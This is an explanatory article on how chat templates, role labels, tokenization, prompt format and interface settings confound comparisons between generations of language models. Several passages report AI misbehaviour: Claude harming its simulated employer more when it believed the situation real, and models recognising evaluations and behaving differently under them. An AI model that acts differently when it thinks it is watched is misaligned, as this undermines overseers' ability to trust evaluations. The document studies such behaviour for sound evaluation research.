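# Prompt format, chat templates and instruction hierarchy in comparisons of language model generations

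## How a request becomes the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta release these models in generations, and evaluators test how behaviour changes from one generation to the next. They often send the same prompt to an older and a newer model and attribute any difference in the answers to the models themselves. However, an evaluator seldom writes all the text a model reads. Software adds role labels, boundary markers and sometimes entire instructions to the prompt, and these additions differ between models, so the two models may not have received the same test.

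### Tokens, roles and templates

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Each token has an integer ID in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the IDs so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Conversations are processed the same way. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* points out that every language model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developers trained it to chat.

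Developers first train a "base" model on general text, and this model may respond to a question by simply extending it. To make it answer instead, they train it further on example conversations. Each conversation is written as one long text, with markers that show where a message begins, who wrote it and where it ends. After this training, the model responds to the marker that opens the assistant's turn by producing an assistant's reply and then a marker that ends the turn, where the software stops. Many of these markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure. In gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for anyone to run, the token that opens a message has the ID 200006 and the token that closes it has the ID 200007. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* notes that such IDs get their meaning from the particular model trained with them,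 so markers from another model may not work even if a person can understand them.

A message's role is the label that names its source. Most formats have at least a user role for the person's messages and an assistant role for the model's own, and many have a system role for directions on how to behave. The gpt-oss format has five roles, ranked by priority for when instructions conflict. Its system message holds the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort, while its developer message holds what most people would call the system prompt. User and assistant messages work as usual, and a tool message returns the output of a program that the model has called. Role names vary between formats. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 format has an "ipython" role where other formats have "tool".

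Role labels can change a model's behaviour even when the words stay the same. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as a wrong multiplication, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They then presented an exact copy of the false step in messages with different roles. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the error in about 3% of arithmetic problems when the copy was in a tool response, and in about 87% when it was in a memory block inside a system message. Each condition had only 30 problems. Models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the rates of explicit rejection understate how often they could compute the correct result.

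A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages with roles into the single text that a model reads. It is usually a short program stored alongside the tokenizer. Hugging Face introduced this arrangement in October 2023 because developers had trained models on very different formats and users had to find and copy the right one by hand. Its announcement, *Chat Templates* (2023), called a wrong format "a silent error", meaning that the software reports no fault but the model performs worse.

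### One request under two templates

An example request has the system message "Answer in one word." and the user message "What is the capital of France?" The table describes, from start to finish, the text that the Llama 3 and Gemma 4 templates produce from this request. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the Llama 3 template marker by marker, and Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes the Gemma 4 template. Words in quotation marks appear verbatim in the text.

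| Part of the text | Llama 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | start-of-text token | none in Google's examples |
| Opening of the system turn | start-of-header token, "system", end-of-header token, two newlines | start-of-turn token, "system", one newline |
| System message | "Answer in one word." | "Answer in one word." |
| Close of the system turn | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token, one newline |
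| Opening of the user's turn | start-of-header token, "user", end-of-header token, two newlines | start-of-turn token, "user", one newline |
| User message | "What is the capital of France?" | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Close of the user's turn | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token, one newline |
| Opening of the assistant's turn | start-of-header token, "assistant", end-of-header token, two newlines | start-of-turn token, "model", one newline |

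Each Llama 3 marker is a name with underscores, enclosed between `<|` and `|>`. Gemma 4 opens a turn with `<|turn>` and closes it with `<turn|>`. The evaluator's two messages total 49 characters, to which Llama 3's template adds 170 characters of markup and Gemma 4's adds 55. These counts include newlines because they are part of the format the developers trained the model on.

The last row of the table prompts the model to answer. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue writing the user's message.

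Settings outside the messages can also change the text. A forum thread titled *prompt template* shows that when a user turns off Gemma 4's "thinking" mode, the template inserts an empty, closed block for thoughts after the opening of the assistant's turn. The user who started the thread got garbage from the model with this block in place and sensible text after deleting it, but this is one person's experience, without measurements.

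Templates may also add words that nobody in the conversation wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows in an appendix the text that Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B receive for the same user message. Dream-7B's template puts the system message "You are a helpful assistant." before it, while LLaDA-8B's template adds no system message. OpenAI's basic system message for gpt-oss identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives a knowledge cutoff and the current date. Because the date changes, an evaluator who repeats a test a week later may send slightly different text without editing the prompt.

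### When the request and the template do not fit

Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models have only two roles, user and model. Answering a question in *tokenizer chat_template has no role system*, a member of the Gemma team said the team left out the system role to simplify its internal pipeline.

The software may refuse a system message sent to such a model. In *Error*, sbhctashi reported that the template of gemma-2-2b rejected a whole request because it contained a system role. The evaluator can instead put the instruction at the top of the first user message, as Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* advises. The example above then becomes a single user turn containing "Answer in one word.", a blank line and the question. The model still receives all the words, but nothing marks the first sentence as coming from anyone other than the user.

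A message can also drop out of the test. Gemma 3 has no tool role either, so when Chen and colleagues tried to place their false step in a tool response, the condition became identical to the baseline and the measured gain was exactly zero. They recorded the result as not applicable. If they had overlooked the missing role, the zero would have looked like a finding about the model.

Doubled start tokens are a smaller fault and harder to see. Many templates include the start-of-text token, and the tokenizer may add another if it then processes the finished text as ordinary text. In a forum thread on the problem, kz919 printed the token IDs for a request to a Llama 3.2 model, which begin 128000, 128000, 128006, 882, 128007, 271. The start token, 128000, appears twice. The other four IDs open the user's turn and stand for the start-of-header token, the word "user", the end-of-header token and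 a pair of newlines. Stopping the tokenizer from adding special tokens removes the duplicate. It is unclear how much harm the duplicate does. Hugging Face's guide warns that duplicates hurt performance, whereas the reply in the thread reported little effect on quality, and neither gives a figure.

### Four senses of "the same prompt"

An evaluator who says two models received "the same prompt" may mean any of four things. The prompts may share an intention, asking for the same thing but perhaps in different words or a different layout. They may be the same request, with the same messages and settings sent to the interface. They may be the same rendered text, character for character, after the template has run. Or they may be the same sequence of token IDs. This sequence is the rendered prompt, and it is all that the model receives.

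Sharing an intention is the loosest of these. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment that kept each model and the user's intent fixed and varied only the scaffolding, meaning the system-level instructions and structure around the user's words. The scaffolding had qualitatively different effects on the three models. One scaffold raised one model's score for a behaviour to the maximum but left GPT-4o's score for that behaviour unchanged.

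Different requests can also produce the same text. The Llama 3.1 template that a user quotes in *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?* trims blank space from both ends of every message, so an evaluator who used it to test whether a trailing newline affects the answers would send the model the same text twice. The text of a message can also depend on what comes after it in the conversation. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose template writes an empty thinking block before a tool call while that call is the assistant's latest turn, but leaves the block out when it renders the conversation again with the tool's result. LMSYS (2026), which works on software for serving models, says that a message's token IDs can likewise depend on when the software renders the message and what it renders with it.

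Identical text can become different tokens because there are usually several ways to build a string from a model's vocabulary. In Microsoft's example, a model generates "HAVING" as "H" plus "AVING", but if software stores the word as text and tokenizes it again, the result may be "HAV" plus "ING". In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, two prompts look the same when printed, but one reaches the model as three tokens and the other as two, because the second lost a newline during processing.

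In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of tokens matters. They randomly cut the text of 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens than the tokenizer would normally choose and gave it to three chat-trained models. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. On one set of easy science questions, Qwen lost about 2 points and OLMo 37. Other cuts helped, and grouping the digits of long numbers from the right raised Llama's accuracy on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Random cutting throughout a prompt is far harsher than a lost newline, so these losses are a poor guide to the effect of everyday accidents. But they show that the same change can hurt one model much more than another, which is enough to distort a comparison between them.

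Holding the text or the tokens constant across models may not avoid these problems. Models can read identical tokens only if they share a vocabulary, because token number 128000 marks the start of a text for Llama 3 but means something else in another vocabulary. If the text is identical instead, at least one model may have to read a format it wasn't trained on. In a related case, *Chat Templates*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, reports that Llama 2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without it, a difference that could be mistaken for progress if it appeared between generations.

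Evaluators do not have this choice with many commercial models. According to Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI published its template in March 2023, announced five months later that it would stop documenting changes, and has since described the gpt-oss format, which closely resembles the one for its closed models. Anthropic and other leading developers do not disclose their templates. With those models, an evaluator can keep the request the same but cannot inspect the text the model reads.

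### Comparing generations, and comparing contexts

Evaluators accept these difficulties because comparing models answers questions that testing one model cannot. A company that plans to replace an older model needs to know what will change for its users, and a safety researcher wants to know whether a worrying tendency is growing or fading across releases.

Often the tendency being compared is context-dependence, meaning how differently a model acts in two situations. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, researchers placed Claude in a simulated company where it could harm its employer, and told it to assess before acting whether the situation was a test or real. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a simulated deployment is informative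 only if behaviour in it indicates behaviour in similar real deployments, which it may not if the model recognises the test and acts on that recognition. Generations may differ in this respect, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by other researchers, who trained a model to write type hints (harmless, optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment. Suppose a newer model trained this way writes them for 90% of prompts that look like evaluations and 10% of prompts that look like ordinary use. Its behavioural separation, the rate in the first context minus the rate in the second, is 80 percentage points. An older model that writes them half the time in both contexts would have a separation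 of zero, even though it writes more of them in ordinary use than the newer model does. A rate from one context alone would not show that only the newer model behaves differently between the two.

The two prompts in such a pair should differ only in the situation they describe. The protocol in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a planned check that the differences stay inside marked slots and do not change the authority of the instructions, the constraints of the task or the output format. Comparing two generations requires one such pair for each model, or four rendered prompts. Each pair may pass the check even if the newer model's template puts the sentence about the situation in a system turn and the older model's template can put it only in the user's turn. The two separations would then come from different tests.

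## What makes two generations' results comparable

Two generations rarely read identical text, so a useful definition of comparability can't require it. It can require that the choice of format leaves the difference between the models unchanged. Let Y(m,f) be the score of model m when the evaluator writes the request in format f. The score may be an accuracy or the rate of some behaviour. Each model's chat template counts as part of m because it comes with the model, while f covers only what the evaluator chooses, such as plain text or JSON (a notation of braces and quotation marks that programs use to exchange data). The generational gap under format f is

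D(f) = Y(new,f) − Y(old,f)

Suppose both models score 5 points lower in JSON than in plain text. The 5 points drop out in the subtraction, and the gap is the same in both formats. If only the older model loses 5 points, the gap is 5 points wider in JSON. This change in the gap is the format-by-generation interaction:

D(JSON) − D(plain) = [Y(new,JSON) − Y(new,plain)] − [Y(old,JSON) − Y(old,plain)]

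The right-hand side is the format's effect on the newer model minus its effect on the older one. Even small format effects can distort the comparison if they differ between the generations, while a large effect that is the same for both cancels out.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) presents a statistical model with the same structure. Each score is a sum of terms, including one for the prompt variant, one for the model and one for the particular combination of the two. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the prompt term but leaves the combination terms, and adding more test questions doesn't shrink them. An evaluator who runs ten times as many questions in Markdown gets a more precise estimate of the gap between the models in Markdown, but learns nothing about the gap in JSON.

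Messing requires the prompt variants in such a comparison to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, since changing any of these may change what the test measures. Writing a question in JSON can meet this condition, but asking for the answer in JSON does not, because it changes the answer format.

Two generations' results are comparable over a set of formats only if D(f), the gap between their scores in format f, is the same for every format in the set, within a tolerance that the evaluator states. This condition is not sufficient. If the newer model's training data included the test questions, its score would reflect memory while the older model's reflected ability, but the gap could still be the same in every format.

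### Measuring the same thing in both models

Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, calls the missing condition measurement invariance: the test measures the same thing in the same way in every group that takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a formal definition that Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test result, ξ is the trait behind it, which is not directly observable, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of results. For people or models with the same level of the trait, this distribution does not depend on the group. If the groups are generations, an older and a newer model with equal knowledge of law should have the same chance of any given score on a law test.

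The comparison can also be between occasions rather than groups of people. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that set out to compare soldiers' post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The level of stress at which soldiers gave a particular answer was unstable, so the researchers recommended treating the earlier and later scores as measures of different things. Interview mode in surveys is a close counterpart to prompt format, since people may answer differently on the web, by phone and face to face. Exact invariance rarely holds, and some researchers test for an approximate version that allows small differences between groups.

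The same requirement applies to two versions of one test, such as a prompt in two formats. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses it for tests of social bias in different languages.

Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot take invariance for granted between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can raise a model's average score by training it further on law, but that would not mean the model had become more intelligent in general. Since developers train their models on different data, the same score may reflect different mixtures of abilities. The argument applies to benchmark scores read as measurements of a trait. They accept that a leaderboard can still rank models by how well they do on a particular set of questions.

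Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such differences in data from thousands of models. For each question in five benchmarks, they estimated whether families such as Llama and Qwen did better or worse than their general performance would predict. They then rescored models on the half of the questions where the families differed least. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when the questions were a matched random half. Near-tied pairs from the same family also swapped about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection. The family labels come from model names, so successive releases in a line can belong to one family. A one-point gain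 between generations may therefore depend on which questions the benchmark contains, but a 20-point gain is much less likely to.

An evaluator can also check one consequence of invariance by changing the format. Suppose that, in each format, more of the trait always means a higher expected score, and that this relation is the same for both generations. Then the generation with more of the trait must have the higher expected score in every format, though the size of the gap may vary. If the ranking reverses between formats by more than chance would explain, the score in at least one format depends on something other than the trait.

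### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four formats

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Markdown marks headings with # signs, and YAML arranges text in labelled lists. The models are now of historical interest, but the published scores cover every combination of model and format, so a reader can compute the gaps between them. The table gives scores as percentages and gaps in percentage points for MMLU and for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems in which an answer is correct if the code passes a series of tests.

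| Format | MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | MMLU, GPT-4-1106 | Gap | HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | HumanEval, GPT-4-32k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 81.0 | +26.5 | 40.2 | 76.2 | +36.0 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.2 | +31.2 | 54.3 | 75.6 | +21.3 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 80.8 | +24.4 | 42.7 | 68.3 | +25.6 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 73.9 | +14.2 | 59.8 | 22.0 | −37.8 |

GPT-4 outscores GPT-3.5 on MMLU in every prompt format, but its lead varies widely between them. Switching from Markdown to JSON raises GPT-3.5's score by 9.7 points and lowers GPT-4's by 7.3, which shrinks the lead by 17 points. An evaluator who used only Markdown would report more than twice as much progress as one who used only JSON.

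This interaction would remain if the scores were not percentages, because JSON helps one model and hurts the other on any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, distinguish interactions like this, in which one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect, from those that some order-preserving change of scale can remove. The reversal can be easy to miss in a graph with formats along the horizontal axis, where the lines for the two models never cross because GPT-4 always scores higher. With models along the axis, the lines for Markdown and JSON cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with an interaction whose lines cross in only one of its two graphs.

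On HumanEval, changing the prompt format reverses the models' ranking. GPT-4-32k leads GPT-3.5 by 36 points in plain text and trails it by about 38 in JSON. He and colleagues examined the outputs and found that GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning in plain text and then stopped without producing any code. They suggest a link to the "laziness" in completing tasks that OpenAI said it had fixed in a later version of GPT-4-turbo. The scoring software may also have missed some code because of an unusual layout, but this was not the main cause of the low score.

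The JSON score is therefore a poor measure of GPT-4-32k's ability to program. It mostly reflects whether the model got as far as writing a program, and the model scored far higher in the other three formats. An operator who planned to use exactly that JSON prompt would still need to know about the failure, but the score can be misleading as a comparison of two models' abilities. The other GPT-4 version, GPT-4-1106, scored 86.6% in JSON, so the failure did not extend to GPT-4 models in general.

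Extraction is harder to rule out for MMLU. He and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses in Markdown and JSON to only 16% of the questions. Its accuracy in the two formats was 50.0% and 59.7%, so even if the two sets of answers were otherwise unrelated, both should be correct, and therefore the same, on about 30% of questions. Either the comparison included more of each response than the chosen option, or some answers were not recognized as options.

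*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scoring method can affect how much models' rankings change between prompt templates. The study tested seven models with 12 templates that varied in wording and in how they labelled the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it first scored four open models by the probability each assigned to the answer options. The average rank correlation between templates was only 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the correlation rose to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set, the same change raised it only from 0.15 to 0.50. Better scoring would probably remove part of a measured interaction between model and template, but an evaluator can't assume that it would remove all of it.

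The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. He et al. intended to keep the content constant across formats, and their appendix prints the prompts for one task, finding names in financial documents. The Markdown version specifies the reply for sentences that contain no names, but the YAML version omits this instruction. For this task at least, the missing instruction may explain some of the apparent effect of format.

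Choosing the best format on one model and using it for both would not have solved the problem. He et al. listed each model's best formats, including any whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from the top, and divided the number of formats on both models' lists by the number on at least one. The result was often below 0.2 for a GPT-3.5 model and a GPT-4 model, and above 0.7 for two models of the same series. They tested only four formats, so a value below 0.2 on a single benchmark means that the two models had no best format in common. Tests with FormatSpread, a tool for searching many small variations in format, also found that a format's score on one model correlates only weakly with its score on another.

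The ranking of more recent models can also change with the prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini on some benchmarks when each model received its best-performing prompt, and that o3 Mini's average lead shrank from an initial 6 points. These models come from different developers, and the prompting methods changed the instructions as well as the layout, so the result is only indirect evidence about how format affects comparisons between generations. Other later evidence suggests that results are stable across prompts. For example, Messing found that prompt terms explained only 2.7% of the variance in an MMLU test.

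### When the score is a difference between contexts

Behavioural separation is a difference between two rates, and this subtraction sometimes removes the effect of format before any comparison between generations. The following invented numbers show a case where it doesn't.

| Model | Format | Rate in context A | Rate in context B | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | First | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
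| Old | Second | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| New | First | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| New | Second | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

An evaluator would report that separation grew by 20 points between generations if they used the first format, and that it did not grow if they used the second. Testing only the older model would not reveal this dependence on format, because its rates are the same in both.

A change of format leaves a model's separation unchanged when it moves the rates in both contexts by the same number of percentage points, because separation is the rate in context A minus the rate in context B. For the new model, moving to the second format lowers the rate in A by 15 points and raises it in B by 5, so the separation falls by 20. If the format had lowered both rates by 15 points, to 45% and 15%, the separation would have stayed at 30.

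The comparison between generations can still be valid when the format's effect doesn't cancel within each model. If the second format had reduced the old model's separation by 20 points too, from 10 to −10, the growth between generations would have been 20 points under either format. Evaluators who want to report the size of each separation, and not only its growth, need the effect to cancel within each model.

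Equal shifts become unlikely when rates are close to 0% or 100%. A behaviour that occurs 3% of the time, for example, can't become 10 points rarer. Rohrer and Arslan illustrate this in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* with simulated data on a mentoring programme for employees. Mentoring reduced the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The effect was larger on-site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but mentoring cut the risk of quitting by 76% among remote workers and by only 30% on-site. The effect was also larger for remote workers in log-odds, a scale with no floor or ceiling that takes the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

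The same arithmetic can produce an apparent change between generations. In another invented example, an older model shows a behaviour 95% of the time in context A and 60% in context B, and a newer model shows it 50% and 5% of the time. The separation between contexts grows from 35 points to 45, an increase of 10. Suppose a different format raises the log-odds of the behaviour by one for both models in both contexts. The older model's rates become 98% and 80%, and the newer model's become 73% and 13%. The separation now grows from about 18 points to 61, an increase of 43. The format's effect was uniform on one reasonable scale, but it more than quadrupled the reported growth.

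This interaction is removable in the sense of Wagenmakers and colleagues, because it disappears when the evaluator converts the rates to log-odds. The interaction in the earlier table is not removable, because the second format lowers the new model's rate in one context and raises it in the other, and no order-preserving change of scale can make those two shifts equal.

Floors can also hide context-dependence. If a format suppresses a behaviour so strongly that a model almost never shows it, the separation will be near zero even if the model would otherwise act differently in the two contexts. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that small differences are very hard to detect at such extremes, so a result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that no difference exists.

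Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale to suit the decision. An operator who wants to know how many more incidents to expect in deployment needs percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether an underlying tendency has changed may prefer log-odds, but must then assume that the tendency is related to the observed rate through log-odds. Both can calculate what they need from the rates in the two contexts, but not from the difference alone, since 10 points could mean 12% against 2% or 55% against 45%.

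## Changes in chat templates and request interfaces

OpenAI's Responses API, through which other programs use its models, accepts a developer's instructions either in a separate "instructions" field or in a message within "input", the list that also holds the user's messages. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, starting with the GPT-6.2 models, the server places the contents of the "instructions" field after the input. With earlier models, they come before the input. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the older order: a system message that OpenAI controls, the definitions of any tools, the instructions, and then the input.

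The table shows both orders for a request with "Answer in one word." in the instructions field and "What is the capital of France?" in the input.

| Position | Earlier models | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's system message | OpenAI's system message |
| 2 | Tool definitions, if any | Tool definitions, if any |
| 3 | "Answer in one word." | "What is the capital of France?" |
| 4 | "What is the capital of France?" | "Answer in one word." |

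The distance between the two positions grows as the conversation gets longer. If the user then asks about Spain, an earlier model's prompt starts with the instruction, followed by the first question, the answer "Paris" and the second question. In GPT-6.2's prompt, the instruction comes after all three.

The new order saves money. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching explains that developers can now change these instructions between requests and still get a discount on the earlier text, which the server has already processed. It is an open question how much the move changes answers, but order can affect them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to put long documents above the question and instructions, and reports that this improves performance on all Anthropic models.

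The move could distort a test of context-dependence that states the situation in the instructions field. The sentence "This is a live deployment" would appear before the task in an older model's prompt, but just before the answer in GPT-6.2's. If GPT-6.2 then showed a larger behavioural separation, either the model or the sentence's position could be the cause.

An evaluator can restore the old order by moving the instructions into a developer message at the start of the input. On earlier models, this should make no difference, because a user in the forum thread *Response Endpoint* describes the two methods as identical in name and function.

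OpenAI warns that changing the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before answering, can also change the hidden instructions in OpenAI's own system message. It tells developers who used "none" or "minimal" to use "low" with GPT-6.2. An evaluator who ran an older model without reasoning therefore has to change the setting, and may get a different system message too.

### From Qwen2.5 and QwQ to Qwen3

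OpenAI's hidden text is not public, but anyone can read the templates of Alibaba Cloud's open Qwen models. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares the Qwen3 template with those of two predecessors, Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model QwQ. The table shows what each template adds, besides the usual role markers, to a request with one user message and no system message.

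| Template | Before the user's turn | After the opening of the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | nothing |
| QwQ | nothing | an opening "think" tag |
| Qwen3, thinking on | nothing | nothing |
| Qwen3, thinking off | nothing | an empty pair of "think" tags |

Qwen3 can still name its creator without the default system prompt. If an evaluator asks both generations who made them, Qwen2.5 can copy the answer from its default system prompt, while Qwen3 has to rely on its training. Sending both models the same system message would remove this difference.

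The reasoning settings are harder to match. QwQ's template opens a reasoning block at the start of every answer, so the model always reasons. Qwen3 with thinking on may reason or answer directly. With thinking off, its prompt includes an empty, closed reasoning block, and the model goes straight to the answer. Qwen3 with thinking off is probably the closest match for Qwen2.5, although Qwen2.5's prompt has no such block. QwQ has no exact counterpart in Qwen3, because turning thinking on allows reasoning but doesn't force it.

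The templates also differ in how much earlier reasoning they keep. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan, and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, reads the result and continues. Qwen3's template keeps all the reasoning after the latest user message that is not a tool result, so the model can still read why it called the tool. When the user asks a follow-up question, the template removes the reasoning from before that question. Hugging Face reports that older models discarded reasoning too early.

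In a long task with many tool calls, Qwen3 may therefore have its plan in context at steps where an older model does not. This helps anyone who uses Qwen3 as released, and the generational gap D(f) rightly includes it. But an evaluator who attributed the whole gap to better planning would overlook the template's contribution.

Templates can also differ in how they format past tool calls. A harness, the software that builds a model's prompts and runs its tool calls, may store a call's arguments as JSON text, such as {"city": "Paris"}. The older templates converted arguments to JSON even when they were already JSON text, which could turn this example into "{\\"city\\": \\"Paris\\"}". Qwen3's template checks for such text and leaves it unchanged. With the same harness, an older model's prompt might therefore contain a garbled version of its past calls.

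### Requests that newer models reject

Some older test protocols now fail because they rely on prefill, a technique in which the evaluator writes the first words of the assistant's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's interface has returned an error for such requests since the Claude 4.6 models. Developers had used prefill to force a format such as JSON, get a bare label in classification tasks, skip introductory phrases and resume interrupted answers. Evaluators can use it to make a model begin with "The answer is:", an example from the documentation of lm-eval, a widely used evaluation package from EleutherAI. The next token is then likely to be the answer itself, which makes scoring easy.

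Anthropic suggests handling interrupted answers by quoting the unfinished text in a user message and asking the model to continue. The words stay the same, but the model now receives them as a user's report of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues' experiment with planted errors showed how strongly a role label can affect a model's response to identical text. A study that used prefill on an older Claude model and a quotation on a newer one would therefore give the two models different tests.

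Evaluators also can't turn off thinking in some newer models. Claude Opus 5 accepts requests with thinking turned off at most effort levels, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same request as an error on Fable 5.2. Thinking is also always on in Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This rules out a direct comparison of how well two generations answer without reasoning. Prompting the model to answer immediately is a poor substitute, since in Anthropic's testing this instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

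Default effort settings can introduce a difference even when both models use thinking. Unless the request specifies an effort level, Opus 5.5 runs at medium and Fable 5.2 at high. If an evaluator omits the setting, the two requests look identical and both succeed, but Fable 5.2, the newer model, runs at higher effort.

A fixed limit on output length can also distort comparisons. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* notes that the same text takes up roughly 30% more tokens than on models older than Claude Opus 4.7, because the tokenizer has changed. A limit of 1,000 tokens now allows only as much text as about 770 did before. Thinking also counts towards the limit, so a model may reach it before writing any of the answer. Scoring software would probably mark the empty reply as wrong.

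Always-on thinking also led Anthropic to remove the option to force a tool call, which Fable 5 accepted but Fable 5.1 does not. A forced call would skip the thinking, and Anthropic found that the model then wrote its reasoning into the tool's arguments, which made them worse. Evaluators who used forced calls to collect answers in a fixed structure now have to ask for the call in the prompt, and the model may not always make it.

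GPT-6.2 no longer supports temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it picks the next one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. Evaluators often used zero to make results repeatable, but the measured rate of a behaviour can then differ greatly from the rate under ordinary sampling. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of choosing a harmful action on every prompt, and the choice depends on a single token. It would choose the action every time at temperature zero, but only about 60% of the time with ordinary sampling. If an evaluator tested an older model at zero and GPT-6.2 with ordinary sampling, the behaviour would appear to have fallen by 40 percentage points even if the two models were the same. A fair comparison requires retesting the older model with ordinary sampling and several answers to each prompt.

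GPT-6.2 also no longer returns token probabilities, so evaluators can't use a common method of scoring multiple-choice tests on it. In this method, the evaluator sends a question with lettered options and checks which letter is most probable as the first token of the reply. That letter counts as the answer, whatever the model would have written next. The method was already a poor fit for chat interfaces. In lm-eval, tests that depend on these probabilities, including MMLU, run only on interfaces that accept raw text, not those that take a list of messages.

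First-token scoring had known faults. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the written answers of six chat-trained models. A model might give C the highest probability among the letters but begin its reply with "Sure" and go on to choose A. On MMLU, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of Llama2-7b's answers and 9.0% of Mixtral-8x7b's. Llama2-7b scored 41.0% from its written answers and 34.9% from first tokens. On survey questions about public issues, Llama2-7b's disagreement rate reached 66.2%, partly because it often refused to answer. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, where first-token scoring would still have recorded an answer.

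These models are old, but the figures show what can go wrong when a new score is compared with an archived one. Llama2-7b appears to improve by 6 points when the scoring switches from first tokens to written answers, although the model is the same. Comparing two models can be fairly safe if both are scored by the same method, whichever it is. From version 0.1 to 0.2, Mistral-7b gained 1.6 points when scored by written answers and 2.0 when scored by first tokens. For GPT-6.2, only the comparison by written answers is still possible, so the older model's written answers need scoring too.

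Studies that edit a recorded conversation and let the model continue face a further restriction. On Fable 5.2, a request fails if the evaluator changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed. The evaluator can drop that reasoning instead. GPT-6.2 drops it automatically after such edits, and OpenAI warns that answers may get worse. Reasoning can also be lost from an unedited conversation. When one organisation sends Fable 5.2 a conversation recorded by another, the request succeeds, but Anthropic's interface removes the recorded reasoning. The organisation replaying the conversation then tests the model without the reasoning that produced the earlier turns.

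### With the native template or without one

Sending plain text without a template to open models of both generations avoids differences between templates, but it can lower scores a great deal, and by different amounts for different models. *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (Towards Data Science, 2024) reports a test of seven open models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words. Each model answered once with its own template and once without, and all seven did better with the template. Zephyr-7b-beta gained the most, 39%, but still had the lowest score. The 95% confidence intervals were between about ±2.75% and ±4.25%, so chance does not explain a 39% gain.

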